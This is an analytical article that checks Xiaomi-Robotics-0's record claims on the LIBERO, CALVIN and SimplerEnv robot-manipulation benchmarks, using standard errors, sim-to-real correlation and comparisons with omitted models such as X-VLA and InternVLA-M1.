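The standard error of an average length is the standard deviation of the 1,000 chain lengths, $s$, divided by the square root of their number, $N$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{0.77}{\sqrt{1000}} = 0.024$$

That is the figure for ABC→D, and the one for ABCD→D is 0.023. The two scores differ by 0.05, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The share of chains completed in full differs more clearly, at 88.1% for ABC→D and 91.8% for ABCD→D, or 2.8 standard errors. The unfamiliar table probably lowered the model's performance, mostly in the last two tasks, where 30 of the 37 additional failures occurred.

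The two scores also come from separately trained checkpoints, and these calculations leave out random variation between training runs, which may be considerable for a model that uses flow matching. Zhang and colleagues avoided flow matching in their experiments because they found that it made results vary between test runs and between checkpoints late in training.

Even so, a gap of 0.05 is small for this benchmark. RoboFlamingo, a model from 2023, scored 4.09 on ABCD→D and 2.48 on ABC→D, and UniVLA's scores differ by 0.22. Xiaomi's gap looks smaller than it is because its scores are close to the maximum of 5, where even a large percentage increase in failures barely changes the average. Leaving D out of the training data raised the number of broken chains by 45% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, from 82 to 119, and by 67% for UniVLA. By that measure, Xiaomi's model still handles the new table better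 than UniVLA, but its advantage is much smaller than it is in the averages. Part of the drop in scores may come from having less training data rather than from the new table, since leaving out D removes about a quarter of the data.

### How much room is left

When Mees and colleagues tested an earlier method on ABC→D, its best version completed the first task in 30% of chains, the first two in 1.3%, and all five in none. By October 2025, Reuss considered CALVIN "almost saturated" and regarded any score above 4.5 on ABC→D as state of the art. He called ABC→D the most relevant setting because it tests a model in surroundings it hasn't seen.

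FLOWER was then losing about half a task per chain, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 reduced that to a quarter of a task. CALVIN can still separate good models better than LIBERO. A perfect model would lead Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by 0.25 on ABC→D, about ten standard errors of Xiaomi's score. A later model would need an average length of about 4.82 to beat Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by two standard errors, so it would have to lose a little over a quarter fewer tasks. For the same lead on LIBERO, it would have to halve the number of failures.

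## Reading the SimplerEnv scores

In SimplerEnv, a model trains on recordings of a real robot and then controls a simulated copy of it, whereas LIBERO and CALVIN use training data that people recorded in the same simulators that run the tests. Xiaomi trained one checkpoint on Fractal, a dataset from Google's one-armed robot, and another on Bridge, a dataset from the WidowX arm. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averaged 85.5% and 74.7% in the two Google Robot settings and 79.2% on WidowX. The runner-up, EO-1, trailed by 9.0, 11.7 and 6.5 points.

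### Copying a real scene

Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SimplerEnv in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) as a cheap substitute for tests on real robots. They wanted it to rank models in the same order as those tests, but they didn't expect a model's success rate to be the same in simulation as on a real robot.

A simulated arm can respond differently from a real one to the same command. To correct for this, Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands in the simulator and compared the simulated gripper's path with the real gripper's path. A program then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that brought the two paths closest together. When the simulator used the real controller's stiffness and damping instead, the simulated arm missed a Coke can that the real arm had picked up.

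The simulated scene also looks different from the camera images in the training data, and the two Google Robot settings handle this in opposite ways. Visual Matching makes the simulation look as real as possible. Li and colleagues put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated arm and objects, and copied real textures onto the objects. Because the Google Robot's arm changes colour on camera as it moves, they averaged results over four versions of the arm. Arm colour strongly affected some models. Octo-Base, an early open model, never picked up the Coke can with the original simulated arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of episodes with one of the recoloured arms. Its success rate on the real robot also fell from 29.3% to zero when Li and colleagues wrapped the arm in gift paper.

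Variant Aggregation, which Xiaomi's paper labels "Visual Aggregation", averages scores over variations of a basic simulated scene, with two variations each of the background, lighting, table texture and number of distracting objects. The scene is not meant to copy the real room. *RoboInter* (2026) notes that WidowX has only the Visual Matching setting.

Li and colleagues proposed Variant Aggregation as another way to estimate real performance, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* presents it as a test of robustness. Their experiments give that reading some support. When they changed the tabletop in tests of two versions of Google's RT-1 model, patterned surfaces lowered real performance by 25% on average and plain colours lowered it by 4%. In the simulator, the drops were 24% and 2%. But Variant Aggregation does not move the camera, and moving the camera lowered performance the most in their experiments.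 One version of RT-1 picked up the simulated Coke can in 92.0% of episodes with the usual camera position, and in 5.3% and 28.0% with two others. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's score of 74.7% therefore does not measure how well it would handle a moved camera.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

To find out, Li and colleagues ran the same models on the real robots and in the simulator, for a total of about 1,500 episodes. On the Google Robot they compared six: RT-1 at three stages of training, its successors RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and Octo-Base. They used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation, $r$, is 1 if the real and simulated scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they are unrelated. The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts only pairs of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order:

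$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; V_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models. $V_{ij}$ is the difference between the real success rates of models $i$ and $j$ if the simulator ranks them wrongly, and zero if it ranks them correctly. Misranking two models with similar real success rates therefore adds little to the MMRV, which averages each model's largest violation. A perfect ranking gives an MMRV of 0.

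The Coke can task under Visual Matching shows how both measures work. On the real robot, the three best models succeeded in 92.0%, 90.7% and 85.3% of attempts. In the simulator, the same three succeeded in 71.0%, 78.7% and 85.7%, which reverses their order. Their worst violations are 0.067, 0.054 and 0.067, and the other three models have none, so the MMRV is 0.188 / 6 = 0.031. The correlation is still 0.976 because the simulator correctly separated these three from much weaker models, the worst of which succeeded in 13.3% of real attempts. With 75 real attempts per model, the real order of the top three could be due to chance.

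The table gives both measures for all four Google Robot tasks.

| Task | Visual Matching, $r$ | Visual Matching, MMRV | Variant Aggregation, $r$ | Variant Aggregation, MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke can | 0.976 | 0.031 | 0.960 | 0.084 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.111 | 0.887 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 0.915 | 0.055 | 0.737 | 0.321 |
| Open the top drawer and put an apple in it | 0.969 | 0.000 | 0.235 | 0.148 |

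These figures come from the paper's full results. Its summary table gives different figures for the drawer task, including a correlation of 0.486 under Variant Aggregation, but calculating the correlation from the success rates in the full results gives the 0.737 shown here. Visual Matching did better overall with either set of figures, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the default.

The evidence for WidowX is much weaker. Li and colleagues compared only three models, and none succeeded in more than 43.3% of its real attempts at any task. The correlations range from 0.575 for the carrot task to 1.000 for stacking blocks, but the perfect correlation means very little because two of the three models never stacked the blocks, on the real arm or in the simulator. Those two results are identical, which leaves only two distinct points, and a straight line always fits two points exactly.

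This evidence doesn't show how well SimplerEnv ranks strong models that perform similarly, which we need to know to compare Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with EO-1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when models have similar real success rates. Jain, Zhang and colleagues found that simulated and real performance still correlate poorly for state-of-the-art models, though they were criticizing existing simulation benchmarks in general, not SimplerEnv in particular.

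The scores also depend on the simulator. When Li and colleagues repeated some Variant Aggregation tests in another one, Isaac Sim, the fully trained RT-1's success rate with the Coke can fell from 89.8% to 41.0%. The correlation with real results was still 0.973, because the two other strong models also scored lower, while the two weakest stayed below 5%. A SimplerEnv score is therefore useful for comparing models, but Xiaomi's 79.2% isn't an estimate of how often a real WidowX would succeed. Xiaomi's own real-robot tests don't provide that estimate either, because they used a different, two-armed robot and different tasks.

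### WidowX: 76 successes in 96 episodes

Each of the four WidowX tasks has 24 episodes. In the spoon task, the spoon and the towel start at different corners of a 15-centimetre square, which allows 12 arrangements, and the spoon can point in either of two directions. The block task uses 3-centimetre blocks and squares of two sizes. In the eggplant task, the simulator drops an eggplant into one side of a sink at a random angle, and the arm has to move it to a basket on the other side.

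Each task has 24 episodes, so Xiaomi's percentages convert exactly into numbers of successes. The table also shows EO-1 and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which has the third-best average.

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Successes out of 24 | EO-1 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the spoon on the towel | 95.8% | 23 | 63.6% | 83.8% |
| Put the carrot on the plate | 62.5% | 15 | 54.5% | 52.5% |
| Stack the green block on the yellow one | 75.0% | 18 | 81.8% | 52.5% |
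| Put the eggplant in the basket | 83.3% | 20 | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| Average | 79.2% | 76 of 96 | 72.7% | 69.2% |

A single episode changes the average by about one percentage point. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.792 \times 0.208}{96}} = 4.1\%$$

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 71% to 87%, and includes EO-1's 72.7%. In about 95 of 100 such tests, a range calculated this way would contain the true success rate.

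EO-1's score is probably even less certain. Its four percentages fit 7, 6, 9 and 10 successes out of 11, but don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 24. If Qu and colleagues ran 11 episodes per task, the average comes from 44 episodes and has a standard error of 6.7 points. The standard error of the gap is then 7.9 points, larger than the 6.5-point lead. Two equally good models would differ by at least 6.5 points in about four comparisons out of ten.

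The number 11 is inferred from the percentages, and a multiple such as 22 or 33 would fit them equally well. The conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, because even if EO-1's score had no chance error, the uncertainty from Xiaomi's 96 episodes would make the lead only 1.6 standard errors.

The lead also comes down to one task. On the spoon, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is ahead by 32 points. On the other three tasks together, EO-1 averages about 76% and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 about 74%. With the eggplant, four baselines did better than Xiaomi's model, and one of them, SpatialVLA, succeeded every time. (X-VLA, an open model missing from Xiaomi's list, has reported a higher WidowX average than any of these.)

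### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Octo, like EO-1, was tested on a different number of episodes. Xiaomi's table repeats the Octo scores from Li and colleagues, who averaged three runs, or 72 episodes per task, because Octo's output is partly random. The π0 scores are consistent with 240 episodes per task, or ten runs of the 24 starting scenes. If π0 was run that many times, its 69.2% average has a standard error of only 1.5 points and is the most precisely measured of the three averages in the WidowX table.

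*ElegantVLA* (2026) reports 200 episodes per task and includes opening and closing a drawer with WidowX, which isn't among the four tasks in Xiaomi's table. The "SimplerEnv WidowX" averages in these papers therefore come from different tests.

Leaving out a hard task can reverse a ranking. MolmoAct has no score for putting the apple in the drawer, so its average can cover only three of the four Google Robot tasks. Under Visual Matching, that average is 71.6%, slightly above π0's 71.4% over all four tasks. But π0 scored higher than MolmoAct on each of the three tasks that both have scores for, averaging 79.6% on them. Xiaomi avoided this misleading comparison by leaving MolmoAct's overall score blank.

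The models also differ in their training and inputs. RT-1-X and Octo used the same weights for both robots, while Xiaomi trained a separate checkpoint for each. According to *RoboInter*, π0, another of Xiaomi's baselines, receives the robot's state as an extra input, while the baselines OpenVLA and Magma were trained on parts of a large collection of data from many robots. OpenVLA's 1.0% on WidowX is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do after post-training on Bridge alone. Settings that papers rarely mention can also change a score, even when the model and tasks are the same.

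### The Google Robot under Visual Matching

The Google Robot scores come from many more episodes. Li and colleagues placed the Coke can in 25 positions and three orientations, for 75 starting scenes. There are 60 scenes for moving one object near another, 54 for opening or closing a drawer, and 27 for the apple task. *E-TTS* (2026) lists the same counts for the first three tasks. Visual Matching repeats every scene with the four arm colours, giving 300, 240, 216 and 108 episodes respectively.

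Xiaomi's percentages fit these totals, as do EO-1's, so the two models probably had the same test.

| Task | Episodes | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | EO-1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Coke can | 300 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 0.7 |
| Move one object near another | 240 | 88.8% | 83.8% | 5.0 |
| Open or close a drawer | 216 | 79.6% | 71.3% | 8.3 |
| Put the apple in the drawer | 108 | 75.0% | 52.8% | 22.2 |
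| Average of the four tasks | 864 | 85.5% | 76.5% | 9.0 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 outscores all 13 baselines, including EO-1, on every task, and its lead is larger on harder tasks. The apple task is the hardest because the robot has to open the drawer before it can put the apple inside, and four of the baselines never completed it. The instruction is split in two, and the robot receives the part about the apple only when it signals that it has finished opening the drawer or when half the time is up.

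Because the average weights each task equally, the apple task makes up a quarter of the score but only an eighth of the episodes. It accounts for 5.6 points of Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 9.0-point lead over EO-1. If every episode counted equally, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would score 88.2% and EO-1 81.7%, a lead of 6.5 points.

For an average of four task scores, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

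where $p_k$ is the success rate on task $k$ and $n_k$ is its number of episodes. This gives 1.4 points for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and 1.6 for EO-1. The standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, so the lead is about 4.4 times that.

That calculation overstates the evidence for the lead because the episodes aren't independent. The four arm colours repeat the same 216 starting scenes, and a robot that can't reach the can in one position may fail with all four colours. In the worst case, colour makes no difference, so the four episodes from each scene count as one, the standard errors double, and the lead is 2.2 standard errors. The true figure lies between that and the earlier one. Luck in the test episodes therefore probably doesn't explain the lead, but it is harder to rule out here than for the lead over FLOWER on CALVIN's ABC→D.

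### Variant Aggregation and the apple

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has its largest SimplerEnv lead under Variant Aggregation, where it scores 74.7% and EO-1 scores 63.0%. Other models still have the best scores on three of the four tasks in this setting. EO-1 leads on the Coke can (91.6%) and on moving objects (81.7%), and MolmoAct leads on the drawer (78.8%). Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 88.2% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on the Coke can.

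These numbers show how much the lead depends on the apple. Four scores that average 74.7% add up to 298.8. Even if Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had equalled the best scores on moving objects and on the drawer, its apple score would have to be

$$298.8 - 88.2 - 81.7 - 78.8 = 50.1\%$$

If it did worse on either of those tasks, its apple score must be even higher. The next-best model on the apple task, Magma, scored 24.0%, and EO-1 scored 23.8%. The apple task therefore accounts for at least 6.6 of the 11.7 points by which Xiaomi-Robotics-0 leads EO-1. The rest must come from the drawer task, since EO-1 did better with the Coke can and at least as well at moving objects.

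Statistically, this lead is at least as secure as the one under Visual Matching. It is at least 2.5 standard errors even if all the variations in a scene's appearance count as repeats of the same 216 starting scenes. However, it comes from the two tasks on which Variant Aggregation scores correlated least with real performance. On the apple task, RT-2-X had the highest simulated score of the six models, 20.6%, but succeeded in only 7.4% of its real attempts. RT-1-X, the best on the real robot with 40.7%, scored 10.1% in the simulator. All six models had low simulated scores on this task, so the test may be more informative about a model that succeeds half the time, but Li and colleagues had no such model to test.

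The Visual Matching lead is smaller but is the best supported of the three. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 leads on all four tasks, and both models appear to have been tested on the same set of episodes. Visual Matching also ranked the six models almost correctly on the apple and drawer tasks, where Xiaomi-Robotics-0 gains most. The WidowX lead is the least well supported, since a few more failures with the spoon would have removed most of it.

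## Checking the record claim against other open models

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has the best average in each of Xiaomi's simulation tables. The abstract of *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* makes the broader claim that the results are state of the art on all the simulation benchmarks, meaning that no published model had done better. But X-VLA, an open model from October 2025, had already succeeded in 95.8% of its WidowX episodes, against 79.2% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. If the two tests are comparable, this disproves the claim for WidowX.

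### What makes two scores comparable

Only scores from before 12 February 2026, when Xiaomi released its model, count against the claim. They must also come from the same test setup, including the same CALVIN setting and the same Google Robot tasks in the average.

The training method also matters. Xiaomi trained its model by imitation, using recordings of robots doing tasks correctly. Some other models start with imitation and then practise in the simulator, which is a form of reinforcement learning. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes how this works on LIBERO. The model makes eight attempts from the same starting scene, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then compares each reward with the others in its group:

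$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If six of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. Training makes the movements in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The program discards the group when all eight attempts have the same result, because there is nothing to compare.

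This practice raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 91.0% to 99.1% on LIBERO, above Xiaomi's 98.7%. The test used starting scenes the model hadn't practised on, but the same simulator and tasks. Practice can make up for very weak imitation training. With one demonstration per task, the model reached 48.9% by imitation alone and 96.9% after practising. Xiaomi's LIBERO checkpoint learned only from demonstrations, so it's fairer to compare it with other models trained that way.

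The models also differ in how many tasks one set of weights covers. *ROCKET* (2026) trains a single model for all four LIBERO suites, which it calls common practice. Xiaomi did the same, but some high scores come from four separate checkpoints. A model can also share its weights between benchmarks, though this usually lowers its scores somewhat. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports 98.9% on LIBERO for a checkpoint trained only on that benchmark, and 97.6% for one also trained on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

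Xiaomi didn't limit its record claim to open models, so open weights don't affect it. They do matter to anyone who wants to use a model or repeat its tests.

### X-VLA

In *X-VLA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) pre-train a model with 0.9 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Xiaomi's, on 290,000 episodes from seven robot set-ups. The set-ups' different arms, cameras and controls make this mixture hard to learn from, so they give each data source a soft prompt, a set of numbers that the network receives along with the images and the instruction. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights, so they come to encode what is particular about each source's robot. To adapt the model to a new robot, they first train a new soft prompt with the rest of the network frozen, then train everything together.

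X-VLA is closely comparable to Xiaomi's model. It also produces its movements by flow matching. According to the *X-VLA* repository, its developers released a separate checkpoint for each benchmark and trained the WidowX one on the Bridge data, as Xiaomi did. Anyone can download the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

On WidowX, 95.8% corresponds to 92 successes in 96 episodes, against 76 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. If both teams ran the usual 96, the standard error of the gap is

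$$\sqrt{\frac{0.958 \times 0.042}{96} + \frac{0.792 \times 0.208}{96}} = 4.6\%$$

and X-VLA's lead of 16.7 points is 3.6 times that. Luck in the test episodes is therefore a very unlikely explanation. The lead is also more than twice as large as Xiaomi's own lead over EO-1, the best WidowX model in its table.

This doesn't mean that X-VLA had better pre-training in general. Zheng and colleagues tracked the WidowX score while they developed the model and found it extremely sensitive to details. Their first version, with no robot pre-training, scored 4.1%. Lower learning rates for the vision and language parts raised that to 39.6%. Pre-training on the mixed robot data then reduced it to 25.0%, and better data processing raised it to 50.0%. A larger network later took the score from 73.8% to 89.6%, and the two-step adaptation took it to 95.8%. With 96 episodes, a single 6-point change could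 be luck, but the full range from 4.1% to 95.8% can't be. Xiaomi might have got a much higher score by post-training the same pre-trained model differently.

On the other tests, X-VLA beat Xiaomi-Robotics-0 under Variant Aggregation, 75.7% to 74.7%, but trailed it under Visual Matching, 80.4% to 85.5%. It was slightly behind on LIBERO, with 98.1%, and far behind on CALVIN's ABC→D, with an average length of 4.43 against 4.75. The repository has since listed 83.5% for Visual Matching and 76.4% for Variant Aggregation. Only the original figures count towards a record in February 2026, but the newer ones would reduce Xiaomi's lead under Visual Matching to 2.0 points.

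### InternVLA-M1 and the apple task

A second model from October 2025 is missing from Xiaomi's tables, and it affects the record claim for the Google Robot more than X-VLA does. *InternVLA-M1* (2025) reports 80.7% under Visual Matching and 76.0% under Variant Aggregation on the same four tasks that Xiaomi used. Its developers trained it on Google Robot and WidowX data together, while Xiaomi trained a separate checkpoint for each robot.

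InternVLA-M1's Visual Matching percentages are consistent with the same episode counts as Xiaomi's. It did slightly better than Xiaomi-Robotics-0 at moving one object near another (90.0% against 88.8%) and worse on the other three tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 leads by 4.8 points overall, about half its lead over EO-1. That is 2.4 standard errors if all 864 episodes are independent, but only 1.2 if the four arm colours count as repeats of the same starting scenes. The evidence that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is the better model on this test is much weaker than Xiaomi's table suggests.

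Under Variant Aggregation, Xiaomi's lead over EO-1 came mostly from the apple task. InternVLA-M1 scored 64.0% on that task, while the best baseline in Xiaomi's table scored 24.0%. InternVLA-M1's higher score seems to come from extra training in locating objects in images, because a version without that training scored 31.4%. Xiaomi-Robotics-0's large advantage on the apple task was therefore over the models in its table, and another laboratory had already found a way to do well on the task.

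### A crowd at the top of LIBERO

According to the 2025 survey *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning*, the average success rate on LIBERO rose from 75% to 98% in sixteen months. By early 2026, several models trained by imitation scored within half a point of each other.

*Spatial Forcing* (2025) reports 98.5% for a modified OpenVLA-OFT. During training, the model's internal representation of each image has to resemble that of VGGT, a network that infers 3D structure from pictures. The same method reached 96.9% when its developers trained the model on one graphics processor instead of eight.

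*Cosmos Policy* (2026) also reports 98.5%, from 6,000 episodes with three random seeds. Its model started as a video generator rather than a VLM. Training from random weights instead of the video model's weights lowered the LIBERO average by only 3.9 points, which supports Reuss's view that the benchmark doesn't require large-scale pre-training.

Being-H0.5 scored highest on LIBERO, with 98.9%. Its VLM has 2 billion parameters, and its pre-training relied heavily on recordings of people using their hands. Its developers trained one checkpoint on LIBERO and ran 500 episodes per suite, as Xiaomi did. It failed 22 times in 2,000 episodes, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed 26 times. That difference is about 0.6 standard errors, so the test does not show that either model is better.

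Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also trails four other models on Long, the suite that put it ahead of EO-1. It scored 97.2%, while Being-H0.5 scored 97.4%, X-VLA and Cosmos Policy both scored 97.6%, and SimpleVLA-RL scored 98.5% after practice in the simulator.

Gaps this small can easily come from how a laboratory picks its checkpoint. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for building VLA models, tested ten checkpoints of a LIBERO model and reported the one with the best average. If all ten had a true success rate of 98.5% and independent chance errors, the best would score on average about 0.4 points above its true rate, twice the gap between Being-H0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

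### The scores side by side

The table compares Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with the six models that don't appear in its own tables. CALVIN scores are average lengths on ABC→D, and all other scores are success rates in per cent. A dash marks a figure or weight release that is unreported or unconfirmed.

| Model | Published | Parameters, billions | Open weights | Training | Weights for LIBERO | LIBERO | CALVIN | WidowX | Visual Matching | Variant Aggregation |
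|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | Feb 2026 | 4.7 | Yes | Imitation | One set | 98.7 | 4.75 | 79.2 | 85.5 | 74.7 |
| *X-VLA* | Oct 2025 | 0.9 | Yes | Imitation | One set | 98.1 | 4.43 | 95.8 | 80.4 | 75.7 |
| *InternVLA-M1* | Oct 2025 | – | – | Imitation | One per suite | 95.9 | – | 71.7 | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| *Being-H0.5* | Jan 2026 | 2 (VLM) | – | Imitation | One set | 98.9 | – | – | – | – |
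| *Cosmos Policy* | Jan 2026 | – | Yes | Imitation | – | 98.5 | – | – | – | – |
| *Spatial Forcing* | Oct 2025 | 7 | – | Imitation | Probably one per suite | 98.5 | – | – | – | – |
| *SimpleVLA-RL* | Sept 2025 | 7 | – | Imitation, then practice in the simulator | Probably one per suite | 99.1 | – | – | – | – |

### Was Xiaomi's choice of baselines fair?

There is a reasonable case for Xiaomi's lists, which include well-known models such as π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, as well as EO-1, a strong rival. Being-H0.5 and Cosmos Policy came out only weeks before Xiaomi's paper, probably too late to include. SimpleVLA-RL used a different kind of training, so leaving it out is defensible.

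Xiaomi also listed higher scores for some of the models it did include than some other papers do. It lists π0 at 69.2% on WidowX, while *InternVLA-M1* lists the same model at 27.1%, and Zheng and colleagues list it at 27.8% in one table and 55.7% in another. Citing one of the lower figures would have made Xiaomi's lead over π0 look much larger.

None of this explains the absence of X-VLA. It had been public for four months and would have been the most useful single comparison in the paper, because it had scores on all three of Xiaomi's benchmarks and Xiaomi's tables don't list any baseline on all three. It had also won the AgiBot World Challenge, a competition at the 2025 IROS robotics conference, and the developers of Being-H0.5 had included it in their LIBERO table in January. Xiaomi's paper doesn't cite X-VLA in its 76 references, although one of them dates from February 2026.

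Leaving out X-VLA may have been an oversight, since new VLA models appear constantly and each has several benchmark scores, but it made Xiaomi's results look better. With X-VLA in the tables, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would have been a distant second on WidowX and a close second under Variant Aggregation. The paper could then have claimed the best results on CALVIN and Visual Matching, but not on every benchmark.

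### A verdict for each setting

- On LIBERO, the record claim is wrong by a trivial margin. Being-H0.5 had a higher score with the same kind of training, but the difference is too small to show which model is better. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was one of several models at the top.
- On CALVIN's ABC→D, the claim holds against every model considered here. X-VLA's 4.43 is lower than FLOWER's 4.53, so FLOWER remains the closest rival and Xiaomi's clear lead is unaffected.
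- On CALVIN's ABCD→D, the claim rests on Xiaomi's own list. None of the six other models in the table above has a score in this setting to compare with Xiaomi's 4.80.
- Under Visual Matching, the claim holds, but with a lead of 4.8 points over InternVLA-M1 instead of 9.0 over EO-1.
- Under Variant Aggregation, the claim is wrong. InternVLA-M1 was ahead by 1.3 points and X-VLA by 1.0. The standard error of such a gap could be more than 4 points if variations of a scene count as repeats, so the three models are best regarded as tied.
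- On WidowX, the claim is clearly wrong, because X-VLA had already done much better.

The negative verdicts are more certain than the positive ones because a single higher score disproves a record, while confirming one would require checking every earlier paper. The table leaves out other candidates, such as Green-VLA and LangForce, so an earlier model may also have beaten Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on CALVIN or under Visual Matching.

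### Scores since February 2026

*Temporal Forcing* (August 2026) reports 98.8% on LIBERO. Its developers trained the model to use earlier camera images as well as current ones. Its four suite scores average 98.75%, which would be 25 failures in 2,000 episodes, one fewer than Xiaomi-Robotics-0. That puts its score above Xiaomi's, but a difference of one episode is not evidence of progress.

Other papers have since claimed first place with lower scores. *OmniVLA-RL* (April 2026) reports an average of 97.6% and the top rank in every suite. *PLaW-VLA* (October 2026) reports 97.4%, the highest average among the methods it lists. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had reached 98.7% months earlier, so neither comparison can have included it. Xiaomi's selective tables are thus fairly typical of the field, where a model's first place often depends on which other models are listed.

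These papers don't show whether a newer model has beaten Xiaomi-Robotics-0's scores on CALVIN or under Visual Matching. On WidowX and under Variant Aggregation, at least one other model already scored higher when Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was released.

### General-purpose models on LIBERO

All the models above learned from robot demonstrations. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested general-purpose VLMs on LIBERO's usual 2,000 episodes without showing them any demonstrations. The VLM receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn. Ordinary control software converts that into joint movements. The VLM then sees the result and chooses its next move.

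OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.3% of episodes at its medium reasoning setting and 80.6% at its maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.1% and 76.2%. These scores are far below Xiaomi's 98.7%, but GPT-6 Astra's best is higher than the 76.5% that OpenVLA, a dedicated robot model from 2024, achieved after fine-tuning on LIBERO's demonstrations.

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, entirely by practice in the simulator. Like SimpleVLA-RL, their method compared attempts within groups. At first the model succeeded in only 1.6% of episodes, so most groups contained only failures and gave it nothing to learn from. They therefore began with Spatial, Object and Goal, where it succeeded slightly more often, and added Long later. By then, its success rate on Long had risen from 0.4% to 39.0% without any practice on those tasks. After training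 on all four suites, it reached 74.4% overall.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 is still a much better choice for getting a robot to repeat LIBERO's forty tasks. The general-purpose approach has an advantage on new tasks in familiar scenes, where Tang and colleagues' model succeeded in 57.4% of episodes. In an earlier study, π0.5, fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations, succeeded in 0.75%.

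## Running the simulation tests again

Xiaomi ran its own tests, but it also released the weights behind each simulation score so that other laboratories can repeat the tests. Two laboratories have repeated some of them. In one rerun, the released LIBERO checkpoint scored 98.1%, against the published 98.7%. On CALVIN's ABC→D, *When One Step Is Enough* reports a score of 4.73, against the published 4.75.

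### Which weights go with which score

Xiaomi lists these checkpoints on Hugging Face.

| Score | Checkpoint | Chunk length | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 98.7% | Xiaomi-Robotics-0-LIBERO | 10 | 2,000 episodes |
| CALVIN ABC→D, 4.75 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Calvin-ABC_D | 10 | 1,000 chains |
| CALVIN ABCD→D, 4.80 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Calvin-ABCD_D | 10 | 1,000 chains |
| Google Robot, 85.5% and 74.7% | Xiaomi-Robotics-0-SimplerEnv-Google-Robot | 4 | 864 episodes under Visual Matching |
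| WidowX, 79.2% | Xiaomi-Robotics-0-SimplerEnv-WidowX | 4 | 96 episodes |

The sixth checkpoint, whose name ends in "Pretrain", produced none of these scores. The two CALVIN names are easy to mix up. A user who loaded the ABCD_D weights for the ABC→D test would get about 4.80, which is close enough to the reported 4.75 to look like a successful rerun, even though the model had trained on the test table.

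The simulators need old software. vla-eval, an open testing tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), provides ready-made packages that run LIBERO and CALVIN on Python 3.8 and SimplerEnv on Python 3.10. The tool runs the simulator and the model as separate programs that exchange messages, so each can have its own software versions. Its first public version crashed at once on every Python 3.8 benchmark, which could delay testing but couldn't produce a false score.

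### Six other models in vla-eval

Choi and colleagues, who published vla-eval in March 2026, tested it by rerunning six codebases on the three benchmarks Xiaomi used, with only public checkpoints. The table groups the results by benchmark and takes them from *v0.1.0*, Ai2's release notes of April 2026. It leaves out combinations without a public checkpoint. CALVIN scores are average lengths, and the others are success rates in per cent. GR00T N1.6 is a robot model from NVIDIA, and DB-CogACT is a version of Microsoft's CogACT.

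| Benchmark | Model | Published | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 96.9 | 97.7 | +0.8 |
| LIBERO | DB-CogACT | 94.9 | 94.7 | −0.2 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 76.5 | 76.2 | −0.3 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 96.7 | −0.4 |
| LIBERO | X-VLA | 98.1 | 97.4 | −0.7 |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.6 | 97.0 | 94.9 | −2.1 |
| CALVIN | DB-CogACT | 4.06 | 4.02 | −0.04 |
| CALVIN | X-VLA | 4.43 | 4.30 | −0.13 |
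| SimplerEnv | X-VLA | 95.8 | 94.8 | −1.0 |
| SimplerEnv | DB-CogACT | 69.5 | 63.5 | −6.0 |
| SimplerEnv | GR00T N1.6 | 67.7 | 59.7 | −8.0 |

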